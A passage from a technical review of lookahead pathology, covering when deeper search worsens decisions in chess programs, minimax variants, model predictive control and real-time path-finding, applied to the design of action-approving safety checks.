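| 3 | 33.7% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 30.1% | 1.6% |

The threshold is 50 percent with two options and 90 percent with ten, because at those rates the average number of branches stays constant from step to step. Early harm helps however rare it is, but unless it is very common, the check still approves the doomed action more often as the depth increases. The required rate can be lower when the environment also moves.

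Kaindl objected that true endings are too rare to explain the success of chess programs. Statistics from the program Merlin at the fourth World Computer Chess Championship suggested that endings usually make up less than 0.1 percent of the positions in a search tree and rarely reach 1 percent. Deeper search helps even when it reaches no ending. Kaindl suspected that endings matter so much in Pearl's analysis because Pearl treats the values of all other positions as independent.

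He also disputed Pearl's claim about spoiled positions. A chess program that searches every move spends most of its time on foolish ones, so most positions at the edge of the search hugely favour one side, and another foolish move would not change which side is ahead. Such positions are easy to evaluate correctly. This fits the real-valued model, in which a deeper search reaches more clear-cut positions without reaching the end of the game.

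### Less accurate scores and better choices

Sadikov and colleagues tested these ideas in a chess endgame where White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. A database gives the exact number of moves White needs to force checkmate from each of 28,056 positions. They added random errors to these numbers, with typical sizes from a quarter of a move to 20 moves, and searched up to 32 half-moves ahead. Because they knew the true values, they could measure how each extra level of search changed the scores.

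In this endgame, neighbouring positions have related values, and White can end the game abruptly by losing the rook or causing a stalemate. Both properties were supposed to make deeper search reduce error, but the scores did not approach the true values as the search deepened. The scores only got worse when the original errors were large, and even when those errors were small, the scores improved slightly at best and some got worse.

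White's play still improved with deeper search. The researchers played out 25,233 positions against a perfect Black and counted how many more moves White took than necessary. When the typical error was below three moves, the number of extra moves fell as depth increased, then levelled off. When the typical error was five moves or more, White could not force checkmate within the 50-move limit.

The explanation was a shared bias. At the last level of the search, White picks the continuation with the shortest estimated distance to checkmate, which is often an underestimate, so the score is too optimistic. Black's choice one level up does not correct this, because nearly all the estimates available to Black are already too low. Most of the bias appeared in the first two half-moves of search. Once the researchers subtracted the average bias, the remaining errors fell sharply with depth, provided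 the original errors were not too large.

Wilson and colleagues give a similar account of a later paper on the same endgame, *Bias and pathology in minimax search* (2005), by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko.

Sadikov and colleagues studied only a program that ranks moves. The inference for safety is that deeper search can itself produce the kind of shared shift that spares a ranking check but misleads a threshold check. Take the earlier danger scores of 20 for Stay and 60 for Go, with a limit of 50. Suppose each action leads to several states with the same true score as the action, each evaluation has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, and the agent can choose which state to enter. The backup rule then takes the lowest danger score after each action:

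| States evaluated per action | Average score for Go | Ranking check chooses Go | Threshold check approves Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 0.23% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 54.4 | 0.03% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 49.7 | 0.005% | 49.9% |
| 8 | 45.8 | under 0.001% | 74.9% |

The same extra states make the ranking check safer but the threshold check more dangerous. They lower both actions' average scores by the same amount and make the scores vary less around those averages, so Go is even less likely to overtake Stay. But the threshold check's limit stays at 50 while the scores fall. A designer who set the limit using shallow searches would need to set it again for deeper ones.

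The ranking check does better here than in the doomed-action example because graded scores keep the two actions from tying.

A ranking check loses this protection if the bias differs between actions. In the example, picking the lowest of two scores lowers the result by 5.6 points on average, and picking the lowest of eight lowers it by 14.2. A dangerous action with many continuations could therefore rank ahead of a safe one with few if their true scores were close enough.

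### Why free evidence should not hurt

The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that seems to rule out lookahead pathology. As Schwarz presents it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent can either act now or first learn the answer to some question and then choose among the same actions. According to the theorem, waiting is at least as good on average if learning the answer does not itself lower the agent's utility.

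The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let P(E) be the probability of answer E, and let U(a | E) be the expected value of action a given that answer. Then

max over a of Σ P(E) U(a | E) ≤ Σ P(E) [max over a of U(a | E)]

The left side is the value of the best single action, chosen in advance. The right side is the value of choosing the best action separately for each answer. The right side cannot be lower than the left, since the agent could always choose the action it would have taken without asking.

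Suppose an action has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 1,000 units, while blocking a safe action means a loss of 1. Without a test, the agent should block the action, for an average loss of about 1.00. Now suppose it can run a test that adds no loss of its own, detects 40 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. An agent that approves everything the test clears loses 1.25 on average, more than if it had blocked every action. An agent that weighs the result correctly calculates that an action that passes still has a 0.13 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. That is above the break-even point of about 0.1 percent, so it keeps blocking, and its average loss stays at about 1.00.

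The evaluations from a deeper search are also answers that the agent can weigh or ignore, so the theorem implies that if they make its decisions worse, the check is combining them badly. In the doomed-action example, the states after an action are either all safe or all doomed. A check designed for this, with both cases treated as equally likely beforehand, could follow the majority of the labels and break ties at random. With each label wrong 5 percent of the time, it would approve the doomed action 0.7 percent of the time at depth 2 and 0.02 percent at depth 3. The rule that looks for a single safe state, given the same labels, approves the doomed action 18.5 percent of the time at depth 2 and 33.7 percent at depth 3.

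Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, argue that it may be false, and that an agent should look first only when doing so makes its action depend on the answer to a question. They discuss problems with inexact observation and with independence. The proof assumes that the agent knows which answer it received and that asking does not itself change the probabilities or the outcomes. A safety check could violate the second assumption if the danger grows while the search runs.

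To weigh evaluations correctly, the agent must also know how often they are wrong and how strongly their errors are related. If it is mistaken about either, the theorem gives no guarantee, however much the agent searches.

### Product propagation

Product propagation is the backup rule that Nau compared with minimax on Pearl's game, which treats evaluations as independent probabilities of winning. If the agent's b possible moves have probabilities p₁ to p_b, the rule gives the position

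1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_b)

on the agent's turn, which is the chance that at least one move wins. On the opponent's turn it gives p₁p₂…p_b, the chance that the agent wins after every reply. Three moves with a 30 percent chance each are worth 30 percent under minimax and 66 percent under product propagation. If every evaluation is exactly 0 or 1, the two rules give the same answer, so product propagation helps only when the evaluation expresses some doubt.

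Its advantage in Pearl's game was small except in deep searches. Nau found that, thirteen moves from the end, the rule's accuracy rose from 62.0 percent at depth 1 to 67.7 percent at depth 11, while minimax's fell from 61.6 to 52.1 percent. In incremental games, where minimax already works well, the two rules differed by less than 1.3 percent.

Wilson and colleagues report that Tzeng and Purdom proved product propagation free of pathology in Pearl's game when the evaluation counts the winning squares. But in Wilson and colleagues' own experiments, which used an artificial evaluation that made random errors 10 percent of the time, product propagation also got worse as the search deepened. Its success therefore depends on the kind of evaluation as well as on the game.

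Assuming independence can be dangerous in a safety check. Suppose the evaluation gives each of 32 states after an action a 5 percent chance of being safe. Product propagation puts the agent's chance of finding a safe one at 80.6 percent. If the states are either all safe or all unsafe, the correct figure is 5 percent.

### Error-minimizing minimax

Wilson and colleagues proposed a different rule, error-minimizing minimax. At every position, it calculates a win or loss from the positions below and estimates the chance that this result is wrong. It then evaluates the position directly and keeps whichever result has the lower estimated error. In effect, it cuts off the search where going deeper seems to make the answer less reliable.

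In their example, the agent moves first and the opponent second, and every evaluation has a 10 percent chance of error. After one of the agent's moves, both of the opponent's replies look like wins for the agent. Searching therefore rates the move as a win, but that is wrong if either evaluation is wrong, which happens 19 percent of the time. The algorithm instead uses its direct evaluation of the position, which has a 10 percent error. After the agent's other move, one reply looks like a win for the opponent and the other does not. The search result there has an estimated error of 9 percent, so the algorithm keeps it. At the root, the algorithm estimates an error of 9.1 percent, compared with 17.3 percent if it had used the search results throughout.

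The researchers tested the method on 10,000 of Pearl's games, each ten moves long, at depths 1, 3 and 5. With the artificial evaluation, the method was the only one of the three rules that did not get worse with depth. With an evaluation based on the share of winning squares, it clearly beat minimax but did slightly worse than product propagation. The same pattern appeared in incremental games.

Zuckerman and colleagues later ran 5,000 games of eleven moves with a 20 percent error rate. At depth 7, error-minimizing minimax made over 20 percent more correct decisions than minimax. They also mixed the two ways of filling the board to create games with intermediate amounts of local similarity. With the artificial evaluation, error-minimizing minimax was better across the whole range. With the more natural evaluation, it was better only when at least about half the squares had been randomly refilled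 to break up the similarity.

They also tried it on kalah, an African game in which players move seeds between pits and try to capture the most. Error-minimizing minimax won more games than minimax at every depth tested, with 10,000 random starting boards per depth. They simplified the rules, for example by removing extra turns, and chose an assumed error rate of 20 percent by trial and error.

Ordinary minimax can skip many branches that cannot affect its choice, but error-minimizing minimax has to search them to calculate the errors. It therefore searches less deeply in the same amount of time, which is a serious disadvantage in games where depth helps. Kaindl made the same criticism of product propagation.

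The algorithm also has to infer what kind of position it is in from labels that may be wrong. Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledge that it often gets this wrong, and found that a small drop in accuracy between depths 7 and 9 disappeared when they supplied the correct kind. The problem could be worse for trap states. With two options per step and independent 5 percent errors, the doomed action has a 14.3 percent chance of looking safe at depth 1 and 30.2 percent at depth 2 under the algorithm's rules, compared with 9.8 and 18.5 percent under the ordinary rule. This calculation extends their method to an agent that moves at every step, which they did not test. The false-safe rate rises because, when one state looks safe and another dangerous, the algorithm estimates an error of only 4.75 percent and uses the search result instead of a correct direct evaluation of "dangerous". That estimate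 would be reasonable if one of the states were safe, but both states in a trap are dangerous.

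## The horizon effect in chess programs and in control

The errors discussed so far have mostly been random mistakes in the evaluation. The horizon effect, in which a search misses an event just past the point where it stops, can make a deeper search choose worse even when nothing is random. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named the effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he attributed it to the interaction between the evaluation and the rules for ending the search.

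### Giving up a pawn for a doomed bishop

Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives a position in which White is bound to lose a bishop. A black pawn attacks the bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black traps it by pushing another pawn to c4.

The program searches three half-moves ahead and then counts material, with a pawn worth 1 and a bishop or knight about 3. Before counting, it plays out any captures that are still available. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, spells out how such a program compares White's options:

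| Moves searched | White's balance at the edge | What the search misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop retreats to b3, black pawn to c4, any move | −2 (bishop lost for a pawn) | Nothing important |
| White pawn to e5, Black takes the bishop, White takes a knight | 0 | Nothing important |
| White pawn to e5, Black takes the pawn, bishop retreats to b3 | −1 (pawn lost) | Black pawn to c4 traps the bishop |

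Pushing the pawn to e5 threatens a knight, so Black's best reply is to take the pawn. The bishop then retreats on the last half-move of the search. Black would next push a pawn to c4, but that move is not a capture, so the program never considers it, scores the bishop as safe, and gives up a pawn for nothing.

On the next turn, the bishop is still under threat, and the program searches for another delay. Berliner expects it to give up a rook for a bishop, which again pushes the loss past the search horizon. He had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

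A program that searched only one half-move ahead would have retreated the bishop. Berliner does not make this comparison, but it follows from the same rules, because after the retreat no capture wins the bishop, whereas the pawn push loses a pawn. The retreat eventually loses the bishop too, but it keeps the pawn. The deeper search shows that the retreat fails and that the pawn push postpones the loss, but it stops before reaching the moves where the pawn push fails too.

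The horizon effect can also turn a bearable loss into a catastrophe. A hypothetical drone with a failing battery can either land on rough ground or fly on. Landing damages it on the third step, for a loss of 3. Flying on causes extra wear, for an immediate loss of 1, and ends in a crash on the fifth step, for a loss of 1,000. The drone's simulation is exact and adds up every loss within its lookahead.

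| Depth | Loss found if it lands | Loss found if it flies on | Ranking check chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 1 | Landing |
| 3–4 | 3 | 1 | Flying on |
| 5 or more | 3 | 1,001 | Landing |

At depths 1 and 2 the check is right by luck, since it reaches neither the damage nor the crash. At depth 3 it reaches the damage from the safe action but not yet the crash from the dangerous one, so it switches to the dangerous action.

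By contrast, a threshold check with a limit of 10 approves flying on at depths 1 to 4 and blocks it from depth 5. Searching deeper cannot make it approve an action it blocked at a shallower depth, because any unavoidable harm that an exact simulation finds within four steps is also included in a five-step simulation. In this pure form, the horizon effect can therefore make deeper search worse for a check that ranks actions, but not for one that compares accumulated harm with a fixed limit.

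Friedel's article, first published in 1983, describes an endgame that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the time instead gave away four pawns, one after another, to postpone losing the rook, and ended up with a draw.

An opponent could also provoke the error. In another position, a chess computer had a knight trapped in the corner and a winning attack with its pawns. If White had taken the knight, the computer would have had nothing left to save and would have won. Friedel instead moved the white king one square away. That put the loss of the knight just inside the computer's horizon, where a pawn sacrifice could push it back beyond the horizon. The computer gave up two pawns this way, which allowed White to draw. Friedel explains that if the king had stayed next to the knight, the computer would have found that the loss was unavoidable and played on correctly.

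### Gains that vanish one move later

Berliner calls it the negative horizon effect when a program delays a loss. In the positive horizon effect, the program takes a gain that looks good at the edge of the search but soon disappears or turns out to be smaller than it could have been.

In Berliner's example, White wants a knight on e5, in the centre of the board. If the knight goes there immediately, Black drives it away with a pawn, and a search of five half-moves finds this. But White can first exchange pawns and then rooks. These exchanges take four half-moves, so the knight arrives on the fifth and the search stops before the pawn attacks it. The program therefore starts the irreversible exchanges for an advantage that lasts one move.

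Sometimes the gain is real but the program takes it too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn that will become a queen after two preparatory bishop moves. A search of three half-moves doesn't reach the promotion and finds only that pushing the pawn at once trades it for a knight, so the program makes the trade. White must then force checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult.

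### Searching past the edge

Chess programmers tried to solve the problem by varying the search depth with the position. Quiescence search, which plays out the captures in Berliner's example, continues beyond the normal depth until the position is quiet enough to evaluate. Without it, a program searching one half-move ahead would take a defended rook with its queen and count a rook won, because it would stop before the opponent took the queen. According to UC Irvine's lecture notes on game programming, *Which nodes to search?* (1997), the search must also let each side stop capturing at any point, since captures are not compulsory.

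This solves the problem for captures, but Berliner's bishop is lost to a quiet pawn move. Worse, the program now follows one set of rules before the edge and a narrower set after it, so it can miss a threat by postponing it until only captures count. Berliner proposed using the same rules throughout. Another proposed remedy was to keep a description of each threat found during the search and check for it again at the end. Kaindl adds that positions with several threatened pieces are hard to judge from captures alone. For example, a pawn that attacks two rooks usually wins one of them, but not if one rook can escape by giving check.

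A selective extension deepens the search along particular lines. Richard Greenblatt's chess program of the 1960s looked two half-moves further whenever it found a new best line. In the bishop position, this would reveal the pawn move to c4 and prevent the sacrifice, but it would miss a threat that takes two moves to carry out. Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" could not solve the problem.

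Later programs extended the search after moves that were likely to be delays. Hyatt (2006), in *Re: What is horizon effect?*, a post on a computer chess forum, names checks and captures as the most common delaying moves. A check forces the opponent to respond, so a series of checks can use up the whole search depth before the search reaches the capture of a trapped queen. If the program searches one half-move deeper for each check, the checks are less likely to hide the loss. According to the Irvine notes, Deep Blue or its predecessors also extended the search when one move was much better than all the others.

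Extensions can make the search grow without end. The Irvine notes suggest counting depth in small units, say 24 per half-move, and never letting an extension give back all 24. Every half-move then uses up some depth, so the search must stop. A quiet delay that the extension rules miss can still push a loss past that point. A 1992 encyclopedia article, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, still called the horizon effect an "unresolved defect" of chess programs. Friedel found in 2020 that a modern program won the rook endgame even with a thousandth of a second per move. But chess programs have an exact simulator and draw on decades of work on which moves tend to hide losses, and a new safety check has neither advantage.

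### Planning that runs into a dead end

Engineers face the same problem in model predictive control, which they use for chemical plants, heating systems and vehicles. The controller uses a model to plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, measures the new state and plans again. If the plan ignores what happens after the horizon, the controller can bring the system into a state from which it can no longer avoid failure.

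Suppose a car's speed, in metres per step, can change by at most 1 before each move. The car is 10 metres from a wall, moving at 3, and its controller plans two steps ahead. Accelerating to 4 and then braking to 3 would leave it 6 and then 3 metres from the wall, so the controller accepts the plan and accelerates. It then finds another collision-free plan and brakes to 3. The car is now 3 metres from the wall, and even full braking would carry it 2 metres and then 1 more, into the wall, so the controller has no valid plan left. The collision became unavoidable on the first step, because stopping from a speed of 4 takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres, exactly the distance that remained.

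A controller avoids this if it is recursively feasible, meaning that whenever it has a valid plan, carrying out the first step leads to a state where it has another. Engineers often ensure this with a terminal constraint, which requires each plan to end in a set of states where a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, the backup is full braking, and the set contains every state with more room than braking needs. The constraint rules out the plan to accelerate, because it ends at speed 3 with 3 metres left. It allows the plan to hold the speed at 3 and then brake to 2, because that leaves 5 metres and braking from speed 2 needs 1 metre.

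After taking the first step of such a plan, the controller can always drop that step and add one step of braking at the end. The result is also a valid plan, so the controller always has one.

A terminal constraint also changes the effect of extra depth. Suppose the car must be stopped at the end of the plan. From speed 3, it can stop in three steps but not in two, so a controller that plans two steps ahead finds no valid plan even on an empty road. Any valid plan can be extended to a greater depth by having the car stand still for the extra steps. With an exact model, more depth therefore removes false alarms and adds no false-safe errors.

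### Putting a price on what comes after the horizon

Avoiding dead ends does not ensure that the controller brings the system to its target. For that, engineers also want stability, which means that the system settles at the target and that small disturbances do not grow. They often add a terminal cost, an estimate of all the costs still to come after the plan ends. The controller then minimises

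ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_N−1, u_N−1) + V(x_N)

where x is the state, u the control action, ℓ the cost of a step, N the horizon and V the terminal cost. Safety critics play a similar role in some of the shields discussed later.

The standard proof of stability assumes that each step under the backup controller lowers V by at least the cost of that step. After the system takes the first step of a plan, the rest of that plan plus one backup step therefore costs less than the original plan, by at least the cost of the step taken. The new best plan costs no more than this extended plan, so the planned cost keeps falling until the system reaches the target.

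*Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) gives a guarantee for controllers that aim to save money or energy rather than reach a particular state. If the first plan is feasible and the terminal conditions hold, the controller always has a feasible plan, never violates its constraints, and has an average cost no higher than that of the best steady state.

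### A longer horizon that makes a controller unstable

Many industrial controllers have no such terminal conditions, which are hard to design. Primbs (1999), in *Nonlinear Optimal Control*, shows that controllers can still need them at the horizons people use in practice, even though a controller with an unlimited horizon is stable under standard conditions.

The example is an oscillator with displacement x₁ and speed x₂. A spring pulls it back toward its rest position, but its speed also feeds on itself, so it needs control. Near the rest position it follows approximately

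x₁′ = x₂

x₂′ = −(π/2)x₁ + 4x₂ + 3u

where a prime marks the rate of change. The cost at each moment is x₂² + u², so the controller pays for speed and effort but not for displacement. Primbs simulated the full, nonlinear system from x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −2, with a new plan every 0.1 time units and no terminal cost. A horizon of 0.2 was unstable. A horizon of 0.3 brought the system to rest at a cost of 33.5, close to the best possible 31.7. Horizons of 0.5 and 1.0 were unstable again.

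Primbs found the same pattern in the approximate equations, where stability returned only at a horizon of 3.79. These equations also make it possible to calculate why, a step that Primbs does not take. With continuous replanning, the controlled system has a net pull toward rest and a net damping, and it is stable only if both are positive:

| Horizon | Primbs's simulation of the full system | Net pull toward rest | Net damping |
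|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Unstable | 1.07 | −0.56 |
| 0.3 | Stable, cost 33.5 | 0.43 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | Unstable | −0.60 | 3.99 |
| 1.0 | Unstable | −1.07 | 4.44 |
| 4.0 | Not reported | 0.16 | 4.70 |
| Unlimited | Stable, cost 31.7 | 1.57 | 5.00 |

With a horizon of 0.2, the controller plans too briefly to detect that speed builds on itself, so it brakes too weakly. At 0.3 it brakes enough. At 0.5 it finds a plan with a lower penalty within the horizon than letting the spring pull the system back. If the system drifts slowly outward, its tendency to speed up partly cancels the pull of the spring, so the controller needs little effort. The drift increases the displacement and therefore the future penalty, but most of that penalty comes after the horizon. Only a much longer horizon includes enough of it to make returning the better plan. As with Berliner's bishop, the extra depth reveals a way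 to postpone a loss before it reveals what the postponement leads to.

Primbs's remedy requires a chosen measure of distance from rest, called a control Lyapunov function, to fall at every step. This guarantees stability at any horizon, even if the controller stops optimising early. But a stable controller can still be inefficient. A simple rule that used such a function without planning ahead was stable, but its objective value was 258, about eight times the optimum.

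Short tests may not reveal the problem. Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne (2021), in *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC*, simulated a chain of masses, springs and dampers with a horizon of five steps. At first the controller behaved almost exactly like the best possible one, but small oscillations grew until it was switching back and forth between its extreme settings. In a second example, controlling the water levels in four connected tanks, a horizon of 14 steps (42 seconds) was unstable. Adding a terminal cost and a penalty for deviations in all four tanks made a horizon of 10 steps stable, but increased the error in the two levels that mattered most.

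### How long is long enough, and for which model

For some systems, mathematicians can prove that every horizon beyond a certain length is stable without terminal conditions. One condition is that the total cost of an optimal plan, however long, is never more than γ times the lowest possible cost of the current step. If the cost is positive everywhere except at the target, a bound that Köhler and colleagues restate then guarantees stability when

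N > 1 + ln γ / ln(γ/(γ − 1))

This bound gives horizons of 3 steps for γ = 2, 23 for γ = 10 and 460 for γ = 100. A shorter horizon may also work, but the bound does not guarantee it. For the chain of masses, γ was above 10,000 with the original costs, and the guaranteed horizon was far more than 100,000 steps. Changing the costs brought it down to 31.

For other systems, no finite horizon is enough. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* reports that this can happen with the usual quadratic costs. It also describes systems that work best in a repeating cycle, on which a controller without terminal conditions can perform arbitrarily badly however far ahead it plans.

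All these guarantees depend on the model being accurate. Suppose the car is 4 metres from the wall at speed 3. Braking needs 3 metres, so the state satisfies the terminal constraint. If ice prevents the car from slowing on the next step, it moves 3 metres and then cannot avoid the wall. The constraint failed because the model did not account for ice. Designers can leave a margin for such errors, but they need to know how large the errors can be.

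*Local Stability and Convergence of Unconstrained Model Predictive Control* (2022) proves that a controller that plans with a linear model can still stabilise a nonlinear system near its target if the model is accurate enough there. Replanning more often reduces the effect of the model's error.

A long horizon can also fail because the computer does not have time to find the best plan. *An Analysis of Closed-Loop Stability for Linear Model Predictive Control* (2020) studies controllers that stop optimising early and continue at the next step. Shortening the horizon can make such a controller stable again because the smaller problem is easier to solve, but the controller then works from fewer starting states.

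Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter, in *Suboptimality Analysis of Receding-Horizon Quadratic Control With Unknown Linear Systems*, study a controller whose model and terminal cost are both approximate. They note that a longer horizon is known to improve performance in their setting when the model is exact. When the model is also wrong, they describe the combined effect of horizon and error as an open and challenging problem, even for linear systems.

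## Measurements in board games, puzzles and path-finding

Chess provides the clearest evidence that depth helps. Across Ken Thompson's experiments with Belle, at depths from three to nine half-moves, the gain averaged roughly 200 rating points per extra half-move, slightly less than the 250 in the tournament that Kaindl describes. Later matches showed that the gain shrinks as depth increases.

*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports matches between copies of Fritz 6, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In each of seven matches, one copy searched one half-move deeper than the other, at depths from 5 to 12 half-moves. Including an eighth match for calibration, Heinz ran 17,150 games. As the depths increased, the deeper copy won a smaller share of its games and drew a larger share. Heinz reported this decline with 95 percent statistical confidence, and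 Haworth recalculated the figures and found stronger support.

The deeper copy lost about the same share of games at every depth. A safety check exists to prevent losses, so the loss rate is more relevant here than the number of wins. But the opponent also searched deeper from one match to the next, so the steady rate does not mean that extra depth had stopped preventing losses. Testing that would require keeping the opponent's depth fixed.

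Match results also average over every position in a game. A program can become stronger overall while it plays some kinds of position worse.

### Positions where deeper search does worse

In 2010, Nau and colleagues looked for such positions in simulated trees and in real games. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, the study defined the degree of pathology at depth d as the share of correct decisions at that depth divided by the share one level deeper. A value above 1 means the extra level makes decisions worse. If a search chooses correctly 80 percent of the time at depth 3 and 76 percent at depth 4, the degree of pathology at depth 3 is 80/76, or about 1.05.

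In the simulated trees, pathology was generally more common and more severe when each position had more moves, the evaluation had fewer distinct values, and positions near each other in the tree were less similar.

Nau and colleagues also simplified the list of explanations by showing that two earlier findings can count as special cases of local similarity. Nau had found that a pathological game can become normal if players can reach the same position by several routes. Other researchers had found that deeper search reduces error if the evaluation is much more reliable for enough positions than for the rest. The first finding fits because two moves that can lead to the same later position share part of their future, so their values are likely to be closer.

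The real games followed the trends in the simulations:

| Game | Opponent? | Effect of deeper search |
|---|---|---|
| Two chess endgames | Yes | Better overall, but worse in 5.5 to 9.2% of positions |
| Kalah, with modified rules | Yes | Worse throughout the game when there were enough moves per position |
| 8-puzzle | No | Worse in 19.7% of positions |

Kalah was the first real game in which researchers found pathology (deeper search leading to worse decisions) throughout. It appeared only when there were many moves per position, as one would expect from Nau's theorem about the number of moves.

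The chess result shows why an average can mislead a designer. Suppose that one more level of search spoils the choice in 9 percent of positions and corrects it in 15 percent, so decision accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. Suppose also that a wrong choice usually loses 1 unit, but 1 in 100 of the spoiled choices is a catastrophe that loses 1,000, while none of the corrected ones would have been. The average loss then rises by about 0.84 per position. If the catastrophes were among the corrected choices instead, the extra level would help more than the gain in accuracy suggests. The share of pathological positions is the same in both cases, so a designer can't use it to tell them apart.

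### Search without an opponent

Most safety checks plan for a single agent with no opponent. In path-finding and puzzles, the usual backup rule for single-agent search takes the lowest estimated cost at every level, because the agent makes every choice.

Bulitko, Li and colleagues (2003), in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search*, found that deeper search can do worse here too, even when the evaluation is admissible and consistent, two properties designers usually want. An admissible evaluation never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal. With a consistent evaluation, the estimated total length of a route never falls as the search follows it further. Together, these properties guarantee that a complete search finds the shortest route, but not that a search that stops early will.

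*Pathology in Single-Agent Search*, by Luštrek, gives an example of a tree with two actions and two continuations after each. The search chose the worse action 46.1 percent of the time at depth 1 and 48.6 percent at depth 2. The better action leads to one good continuation and one bad one, whereas the worse action leads to two that are almost equally good. Since the search scores each action by the best estimate among its continuations, the worse action has two good chances of a favorable score and the better action has little more than one. When Luštrek made the bad continuation even worse, the error at depth 2 rose to 50.7 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Making one of the worse action's continuations bad instead reduced the error to 39.1 percent.

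The two actions in this tree have true costs of 1 and 1.02, so the wrong choice raises the cost by only 2 percent. The tree therefore shows only how deeper search can lead an agent to confuse two nearly equal actions.

Tavčar (2012), in *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search*, tested larger trees, 10,000 for each combination of settings. The trees had 2 to 10 moves per state, and the evaluation had 2 to 300 distinct values. Deeper search did worse in most settings when neighbouring states had unrelated values, but the problem mostly disappeared when their values were as similar as the model allowed. This similarity had a larger effect than the number of moves or the number of distinct values.

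In these simulations, Tavčar made the top grade rarer in deeper trees so that the root would receive it at most half the time. He did this because, if the agent chooses at every level, a single top-graded state anywhere below an action gives that action the top grade. In a tree with 64 end states, only about 1.1 percent of them can have the top grade if their values are independent. A safety check would not have this adjustment. If it labels states "safe" or "dangerous", it may give its top grade to most ordinary states, and the agent's actions will then tie at a much shallower depth.

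The number of distinct values the evaluation could take also mattered in the 8-puzzle. In *Search Pathology of 8-Puzzle*, Piltaver, Luštrek and Gams calculated the exact number of moves needed to solve each of the 181,440 solvable positions. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 moves, except in positions at most seven moves from the solution, and rounded the results to a limited number of values. A search five moves deep chose wrongly more often than a search one move deep if the evaluation had fewer than ten values, and less often if it had ten or more.

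They also studied 125 variants of the puzzle with different sets of allowed moves. Greater similarity between neighbouring positions slightly reduced the pathology. The number of moves had no clear effect, but the variants differed in many other ways, including the length of the longest solution, which ranged from 20 to 46 moves. Deeper search became useful with more than five grades in Tavčar's mazes and more than ten in the puzzle, so a designer can't assume that a number of grades that is safe in one problem will be safe in another.

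### Finding a path on game maps

Video games often have to move hundreds of characters at once, with only a few milliseconds to plan. In *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding* (2006), Luštrek and Bulitko used five maps from commercial games to test a program designed for these conditions.

The program searches every square within d moves of the character. For each square at the edge of that area, it adds the distance from the character to an estimate of the distance left to the goal, which at first ignores all obstacles. The character walks to the square with the lowest total, and the program searches again from there. After each search, the program raises its estimate for the square it started from if the goal turns out to be farther away than estimated. Without these updates, the character could walk back and forth behind a wall forever.

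Over 1,000 problems, the shallowest search produced the shortest paths on average:

| Search depth | Average path length | Squares examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175.4 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 226.4 | 29.0 |
| 3 | 226.6 | 50.4 |
| 5 | 227.4 | 87.0 |
| 8 | 199.6 | 126.4 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 146.3 |

Going from depth 1 to depth 2 made the average path 29 percent longer. At depth 10, the program examined almost 19 times as many squares per move as at depth 1 but still produced slightly longer paths.

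Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much*, repeated the test with 1,000 harder problems, in which the start and goal were 90 to 100 units apart, and found some pathology in 92.8 percent. This figure overstates the effect, because they counted a problem as pathological if the path got longer at any of the nine steps from depth 1 to depth 10. If depth had no effect and the ten path lengths came in random order, practically every problem would qualify, with an average of 4.5 increases. Most of the problems they tested had two or three. In a later summary, Luštrek called the effect "common, but not very strong".

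Random variation does not fully explain the effect. In the 2006 study, Luštrek and Bulitko repeated the count with only those steps at which the share of wrong moves rose by more than 9 percent of its previous value, and 57.7 percent of problems were still pathological. When they compared the depths at the same randomly chosen squares, without any learning, the figure was 4.3 percent. They also checked every square on the maps and found that a search chose the best move at one depth but not at the next in only 3.9 percent of cases.

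Most of the trouble must therefore come from how the program uses its searches during a journey. The researchers identified two main causes.

Learning is one reason deeper search can do worse in path-finding. A character that searches less deeply returns to the same squares more often, so it makes more use of the estimates it has corrected. This gives shallow searches an advantage that doesn't come from the lookahead itself. *Thinking Too Much* controlled for this by letting the character travel as before but judging the moves it would have chosen using the original estimates. The share of problems in which extra depth increased the rate of wrong moves fell from 93.7 to 70.4 percent.

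The other cause is that a program with depth d searches only once every d moves. At depth 10, the character follows a ten-move route before the program searches again, while at depth 1 the program searches before every move. When the researchers made it search before every move at all depths, the share fell from 93.7 to 34.7 percent, and paths at depths above 1 became 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter. However, the program then examined roughly d times as many squares per move.

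Any agent that gets approval for a whole plan at once has the same problem. Simulating ten steps and then letting the agent take all ten without another check extends both the lookahead and the time during which mistakes cannot be corrected. Model predictive control avoids this by replanning after each step.

Deeper search did help in a related experiment where the program searched before every move. Bulitko and Lee (2006), in *Learning in Real-Time Search*, also used 1,000 problems on five game maps, but their character did not know the map at first. It repeated each journey until the program had nothing more to learn. The total distance travelled over all attempts fell from 9,346 at depth 1 to 6,559 at depth 5 and 4,423 at depth 9. This total measures how much travel the program needs to learn a good route, whereas the other studies measured the length of a single journey.

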